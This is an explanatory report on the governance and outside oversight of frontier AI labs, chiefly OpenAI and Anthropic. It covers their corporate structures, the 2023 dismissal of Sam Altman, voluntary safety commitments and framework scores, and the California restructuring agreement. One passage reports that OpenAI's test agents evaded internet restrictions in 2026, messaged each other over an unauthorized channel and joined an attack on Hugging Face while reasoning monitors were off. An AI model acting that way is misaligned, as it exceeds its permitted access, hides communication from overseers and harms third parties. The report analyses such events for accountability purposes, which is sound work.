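# How regulators, investors, employees and the public can check frontier AI labs such as OpenAI

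## How frontier AI labs are governed and who can check them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Legislators define these companies, which they usually call frontier developers, by the computing power used in training and by revenue. Inside each company, a few people decide which model to train next, which dangers to test it for and when to release it.

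At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Anthropic's 2025 policy was similar. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy chose to deploy a model, they would share that decision with the board and an outside trust before going ahead, according to the clause quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic giving the board the final say on a release.

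AI labs' decisions affect people who have no part in making them. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission some months earlier. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the company had not noticed at the time. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Unlike a customer who can cancel a subscription over a lab's choices, the owner of a website that an agent enters has no contract to cancel. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts all of humanity as stakeholders in the technology and therefore argues for nationalizing AI development or moving it to an international institute like CERN.

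The labs' founders accepted part of this reasoning. TIME reported that Anthropic's co-founders thought AI as powerful as they expected would need new governance structures to benefit the public. OpenAI's founders had started from a similar worry about profit.

### Three corporate structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and that usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. Donations did not cover the cost of research, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and sold equity in it. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board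 kept control of the whole organization.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman dropped that part of the plan (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In October 2025 OpenAI completed the revised plan, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

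The Foundation held 26% of the equity when the deal closed, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Although a 26% stake would not normally carry control, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's tax filing valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

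The OpenAI Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, sit only on the Foundation's board. Both may observe the company's board without voting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, warns that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if directors who serve on both boards put the company first. The coalition also found that other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Pressure from investors will probably grow, because OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its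 IPO paperwork*).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a PBC. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders, who kept a bare majority of the general shareholder vote when the company went public in November 2026, control the choice of the other three.

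A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the trust's powers, a provision the company calls a failsafe. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and note that its full details were not public as of May 2026.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company. DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but no foundation or trust is responsible for enforcing that mission.

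### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

The board of an ordinary American corporation works to raise the company's value for its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

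The law does not specify how much weight a board must give each interest. Suppose safety tests on a finished model come back ambiguous, and two more months of testing would cost the company a large contract. The board would be balancing the interests if it waited, and very likely also if it released the model. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess such a decision if the directors made it with care and without a conflict of interest.

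Members of the public cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation's board weighs profit against its mission, and stockholders can only if they own enough of the company. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* gives the Delaware threshold as two percent of the shares, held alone or together. One expert told TIME that this corporate form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". It protects directors who choose to give up profit for the mission, but has few consequences for directors who don't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that directors of ordinary corporations already have much of the same protection, so the legal difference may be smaller than the name suggests.

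OpenAI is a partial exception, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company requires its directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and dropped the designation in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year.

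### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as a director. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, then announced it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Microsoft also promised jobs to OpenAI's other employees, who threatened to leave en masse. Outside investors began pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

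When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, its legal position could hardly have been stronger. No shareholder could vote the directors out, and they had no duty to make a profit for anyone. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the episode, found that they had acted within their broad discretion. But the directors had no way to stop employees from leaving, and without the employees they would have controlled very little. They also had no way to keep the servers running, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off.

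The board also handled Altman's removal badly, so the episode is not a clean test of the board's structure. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no warning, did not make a full inquiry, did not let Altman answer their concerns, and did not expect to destabilize the company. A board with a documented case, a successor ready and some support among senior staff might have held out longer.

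A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale in December 2023 to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman. WilmerHale did not trace it to worries about unsafe or insecure products, to the speed of OpenAI's work, to its finances or to what it had told investors and customers. The summary also states that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot compare the conclusion with the interviews.

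In other accounts, the board's distrust of Altman is harder to separate from concerns about safety. Fortune (2025) cites reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, reportedly said that Altman should not be the one with "the finger on the button". Fried and Reiter think that the directors acted at least partly out of commitment to the safety mission. These accounts can probably all be true. A part-time board learns most of what it knows about a lab's safety from the chief executive, so once it stops believing him, it can't supervise safety either, whatever started the dispute.

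The episode is good evidence about who held power at OpenAI in 2023. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a release and could show employees why, because the dispute was not about whether to release a particular dangerous model.

### Whether structure changes conduct

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examines whether these legal forms affect what the companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, published the report in November 2026. Lévesque uses charters, tax and securities filings and funding data to compare the formal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. She concludes that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest" because they need capital. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in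 the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the abstract that preceded the report, she predicts that stock-market listings will weaken the incentive to put mission first but give activist shareholders and users of securities law new opportunities.

The effect of governance structure is hard to isolate by comparing only three companies, especially when they compete for the same chips, researchers and money. If they behave alike, their structures may have no effect, or may have kept them from behaving worse. Restraint is also hard to see from outside, since a lab that shelves a model may never announce it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests, based on a single dispute, that differences in governance may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to Pentagon contracts.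 Differences between the two companies' leaders could explain that just as well.

OpenAI's restructuring is a more useful counterexample. Because OpenAI began as a charity, two attorneys general had a say over its plans, and the nonprofit ended up with much more control than OpenAI had proposed in December 2024. The attorneys general would not have had that power over a company with Alphabet's legal form. This fits Lévesque's claim that structure *alone* does not bind a company, since OpenAI's structure mattered because outside officials could enforce it.

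*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* tries to explain why missions erode. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for listed companies. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a socially minded company at a premium and make it more profitable by abandoning its social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who would prefer the company to keep its commitments accept the offer. Managers expect this and abandon the commitments first to keep control.

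OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the chapter appeared, and both had shielded their boards from shareholders. The chapter argues that the greater pressure for profit comes from key employees and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Startups are short of cash, so they pay these people in equity. They then want profit as much as any shareholder does, and unlike a shareholder, they can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees fit this description. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

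The evidence here is a theory, the public record of who held equity, and one case. It shows that employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but not that they acted on it, and the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the board. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers denied that money had motivated the staff. One former employee who had signed the petition for Altman's return called the denial false and said that people had millions of dollars at stake in the pending share sale. But the same person said many colleagues had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

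The chapter considers a few fixes, such as tying employees' share awards to safety goals. But these awards typically pay out after three years, and some harm might appear much later. Someone would also have to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted would be the wrong body to do it.

Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter think a mission's guardians may do too much, harming both the mission and investors, whereas most critics expect them to do too little. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its license. After years of litigation and boycotts, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern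 at OpenAI, where the board's dismissal of Sam Altman nearly wiped out investors and many of the most safety-minded researchers later left, some to start potential competitors.

Two failures are a small sample, and an ice cream boycott is quite different from a decision about a dangerous model. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But the paper's point about competition does not depend on the sample. If only one or two labs have guardians, a lab that holds back leaves the opportunity to rivals without them.

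Fan and Nguyen agree with the Harvard Law Review chapter that the public should not rely on companies to install and keep their own checks. They would change corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Weiss (2026) asks when public authorities should require governance structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or stop a company from weakening them.

### Who can check a lab from outside the boardroom

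Not all policy has moved toward outside checks. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Regulators, evaluators, investors, employees and the public each hold some power over a lab, but the 2023 episode suggests that their formal rights don't fully show how much. OpenAI's directors had the authority to act, but they misjudged how others would respond and could not withstand the response. Employees got their way despite having no formal say. The last column of the table therefore includes each group's incentives to stay silent. For regulators, one such incentive can be local prosperity. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, records the thousands of jobs the company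 has brought to the state.

| Who | What they can find out | What they can do | What reason they have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators, including state attorneys general | Whatever a law or agreement obliges the lab to report, plus what they obtain by investigating | Seek penalties or court orders; set conditions on a restructuring; enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors | A public duty, and voters to answer to. Jobs, tax revenue and national rivalry pull the other way |
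| Outside evaluators | What the lab lets them test, read or ask, for as long as access lasts | Warn the lab, and publish as far as their terms allow. They cannot normally stop a release | Professional reputation and concern about the risks. They depend on the lab for future access |
| Investors | Financial reports and, once a company is listed, the disclosures that securities law requires | Vote, file proposals, sue, sell their shares or refuse new money | The value of their holding. Safety counts when a failure would cost them, less when others would bear the loss |
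| Employees | More than any outsider: which tests the lab ran, which it skipped and who objected | Object internally, report to an authority, speak publicly or leave. Acting together, they can defeat a board | Conscience and professional standards. Pay, equity and loyalty to colleagues discourage dissent |
| The public | Published policies, company filings, court records and journalism | Vote, campaign, petition regulators or stop buying. They cannot sue to enforce a PBC's mission | They bear much of the risk, but each person has little time and little individual influence |

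## Checking whether a lab keeps its voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a lab makes without legal compulsion and can usually change on its own. Some of these promises are in joint declarations with governments. Others are in safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which risks a lab tests for, what results trigger action and what action follows. Most of the texts are public, so an investor, a journalist or an official can check them without special access. Checking them takes some care because labs revise the texts and many promises contain conditions that are easy to miss.

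### A procedure for one promise

1. Find the lab's own text, note its date and version, and save a copy. Anthropic (2026) keeps dated versions of its policy online with marked-up comparisons, called redlines. Archives can help with texts that a lab has replaced. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, for example, is an entry for the framework OpenAI adopted in December 2023.
2. Write down who must do what, by when and under which conditions, and keep the lab's verbs. "Will" makes a promise, "may" keeps an option open, and "expect" is a forecast.
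3. Look for evidence in system cards (the reports that labs publish with new models), court testimony, company filings and journalism. Keep the lab's own statements apart from anything an outsider could confirm.
4. Mark the promise kept, broken or untestable. It is untestable if no evidence that outsiders could realistically get would show a breach. A promise that is not yet due gets no mark.
5. Compare the promise with the current text. If the lab has changed it, record the date and the reason given. A lab that deletes a promise before it falls due has not broken it, but a checker who reads only the latest version will never learn that it existed.

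Some commitments take only minutes to check. In a February 2025 progress report, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it planned to publish a revised version of its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, later that year. The revised version is dated April 15, 2025, so OpenAI kept this commitment.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Unlike most promises, the goal had both a deadline and a standard for judging success. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, so a careful record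 of its commitments would list this one as "kept, according to the lab".

Automatic trackers help with the last step, but someone still has to read the changes they find. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a change on September 10, 2026 to the web page of an OpenAI safety framework that only deleted a loading indicator and reformatted a title. Trackers can also miss changes in who carries out a framework when its text stays the same. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. If a framework gives duties to a team, it is worth checking that the team still exists.

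For promises about stopping or delaying a model, there is a stricter test. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a lab's answer to the question of who controls its decisions must contain four things:

- a person who owns the decision and can answer for it afterwards, not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect
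- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else a plain statement that neither has happened

The researchers do not count a reply as an answer if any of the four is missing. A lab that writes only that it has "robust processes for pausing dangerous models" provides none of the four. A lab would meet the standard by writing that a named executive held back a named model for 19 days in March, after two of five reviewers objected. The researchers prefer a lab's admission that it has never stopped a model to a description of its procedures. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since an early objection that changes a decision can make a stop unnecessary.

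The test is only a proposal and has no track record. It also suits only some promises. A pledge to publish a report, for instance, doesn't require the lab to stop anything.

### Joint promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, partly with independent experts, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

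In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what all sixteen companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

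A company that scored zero may guard its weights well but publish nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Under the procedure above, many of those zeros would count as "untestable" rather than "broken". OpenAI's high score reflects how much it discloses as well as how much it does.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but it is much harder to check whether a company is staying within its limits, because each company sets its own and does most of the measuring.

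The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, is even vaguer. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

If a signer releases a powerful model without outside testing, it can say that testing was not appropriate in this case, and nothing in the wording contradicts that. If it shares an alert six months after an incident, it isn't late, because the promise sets no deadline. No one can therefore check whether either promise has been kept. The companies could fix the first with a small change, by promising outside testing before every release of a frontier model or a published reason for each exception.

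### Scores for safety frameworks

The Seoul promise produced enough frameworks to compare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

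A good framework, on this view, starts with a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. It then sets the level of protection that safeguards must provide when a model's test results show a given level of danger. If the safeguards can't provide it, the company pauses.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices together would earn 75%. That gap is perhaps the least excusable, since other industries worked out long ago what a risk officer or an internal audit should do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score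 for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

Most companies also had almost no process for finding dangers outside a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance because they used words like "severe" without saying how severe. To address the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

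These scores measure what labs have written down, and the researchers acknowledge that a lab may do more or less than that. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another scorer might have judged some criteria differently. The benchmark came from earlier work that shares an author with the study. Labs also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had earned it 34%.

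*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can serve as a checklist for reading a lab's policy more quickly. The elements include conditions for halting development, a testing timetable, accountability arrangements and a procedure for updating the policy.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader because it grades companies' practices as well as their frameworks. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade among eight companies, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The institute also campaigns, and in November 2026 it condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that improves itself, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported. Its campaigning is a reason to check the evidence under each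 indicator before relying on a grade, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two safety frameworks with different commitments. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching it. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires.

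Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, calls the newer framework "watered-down" and points to four differences from the earlier one.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at critical capability | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical" standard | No equivalent halt. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
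| Third-party testing | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and if testing is available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves descriptions of the threats, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership | Can propose changes to the framework. Its recommendations inform the written reasons for accepting a risk |
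| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents that advance the frontier, and models that approach Critical capability during development | Covers mainly released models, and internal ones "in some cases" where a model might get around human oversight |

The critics are right about halting, because the newer framework's highest tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the older framework's Critical threshold, but a model that reaches it does not trigger a halt. Their summary overstates the difference on outside testing, because the "will" in the older framework applies only if OpenAI judges that testing is warranted.

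The newer framework is stricter in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion, a similar risk, from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. In the newer framework, OpenAI also promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. But the clearest promise to stop developing a dangerous model is in the Preparedness Framework, which is not backed by legal penalties.

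A framework that applied only to released models would have left out much of what happened in OpenAI's internal tests in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on their internet access. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on those tests.

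#### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

The first real test of the promise to halt came a few weeks later. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model has critical capability if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

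OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold, while some Astra training continued under tighter security. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and stated that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

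It is unclear whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised. OpenAI stopped some work, at great cost by its own account, but it attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack rather than the Critical threshold, and development of Astra never stopped completely. The promise also applies only "until" OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Its August and September posts described safeguards, including stronger isolation of its test environments and monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes. But the framework doesn't say what would meet a Critical standard or where OpenAI must publish it, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An outsider therefore cannot show that OpenAI resumed too early, so the fair mark is "untestable".

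In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, a statement that is easier to judge than its promise to halt. It had not updated the framework when it rated Astra Critical. Because OpenAI wrote only that it "expected" to do so, this was more a failed forecast than a broken promise, but without the update the promise to halt is hard to check. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that it should have written down in advance.

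OpenAI's account partly meets the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues. It gives dates and a duration, and it describes a stop that OpenAI actually used. But it names no individual, because the framework leaves the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", and outsiders had no way to measure the pause. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, came somewhat closer to the standard when he testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but the public still doesn't know when or why it asked.

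On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document a structured case for safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

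OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026, although OpenAI had released Astra by then. In early December, the April 2025 version still appears to be the current one. OpenAI isn't late, because the August statement sets no deadline for the revision. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review that changes nothing may leave no public trace.

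### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. That commitment remained through version 2.2.

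Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals like the bug bounty goal, and regular Risk Reports with rules for external review. TIME reported that the company had dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

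In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years with the policy had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. One shortcoming was that the capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a blunter reason for revising the policy, saying that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead.

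Ambiguous thresholds are a problem, but a lab doesn't have to weaken its promise because of them. If it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can act as though the model has, as OpenAI says it has done in some cases. Kaplan's argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, because the world may be no safer if one lab stops and the others don't. But every lab can make the same argument. Before Anthropic's rewrite, the SaferAI researchers warned that companies that measure their risks against competitors' could lower their standards together.

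OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. If OpenAI does so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. People checking OpenAI's compliance can at least look for the public acknowledgement.

Anthropic makes changes to its policy unusually easy to trace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026, and the company has published redlines for them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A checker needs to compare the old and new wording of each threshold to see whether Anthropic made it stricter, looser or only clearer.

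Anthropic has still held models back under its rewritten policy. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered development as well as release. To judge the pause later, a checker would need to know what has to happen before it ends and who decides that it has happened.

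Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will be easy to check whether the framework appears on time, but whether it commits Anthropic to anything will depend on its wording, such as whether it says the company "will" do something or only "aims to".

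## Enforcing OpenAI's restructuring conditions and existing law

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it chooses, but it can't unilaterally change the conditions it accepted in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding that ends only if both sides agree in writing, and Delaware's are in a parallel statement of no objection. The first serious test of these agreements, and of some much older laws, began in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into another company.

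### Why two attorneys general have a say

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Most companies deal with one only when they are suspected of breaking a general law, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. OpenAI is also subject to their oversight because a charity controls it. The people a charity exists to help are usually too numerous and scattered to organize a lawsuit, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets.

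OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states supervise it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and the California Attorney General cited it as the basis for the memorandum.

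The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most leverage before the deal closed. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's Rob Bonta investigated for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI needed both offices not to go to court, and campaigners were pressing them to intervene, so the company had good reason to make concessions.

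Much of that leverage is gone. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring that so many investors have relied on. The attorneys general now depend on the terms they negotiated and on general law. Anthropic and Google have no controlling charity, so the states can use only general law against them.

### What the California memorandum requires

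Of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs, the table covers ten that give outsiders or the OpenAI Foundation some power over the company. It marks them the same way as voluntary commitments. Much of the record comes from Not For Private Gain, which reviewed the agreements clause by clause in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published about a year after the deal, covers some later events.

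| Paragraph | What it provides | The record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, while it holds its special "Class N" shares | The Foundation still holds the shares | Kept |
| 8 | The company's charter makes directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' money, on safety and security | The charter contains the rule. Outsiders can't see how directors apply it | Wording kept, conduct untestable |
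| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety practices and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | The committee exists. OpenAI has not published the contract | Untestable |
| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release | The SSC's chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Kept, according to the chair |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 | Kept |
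| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | OpenAI had published none by early September 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 18 | Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Neither side has published dates or contents | Untestable |
| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | No such event had become public by September 2026 | No mark |
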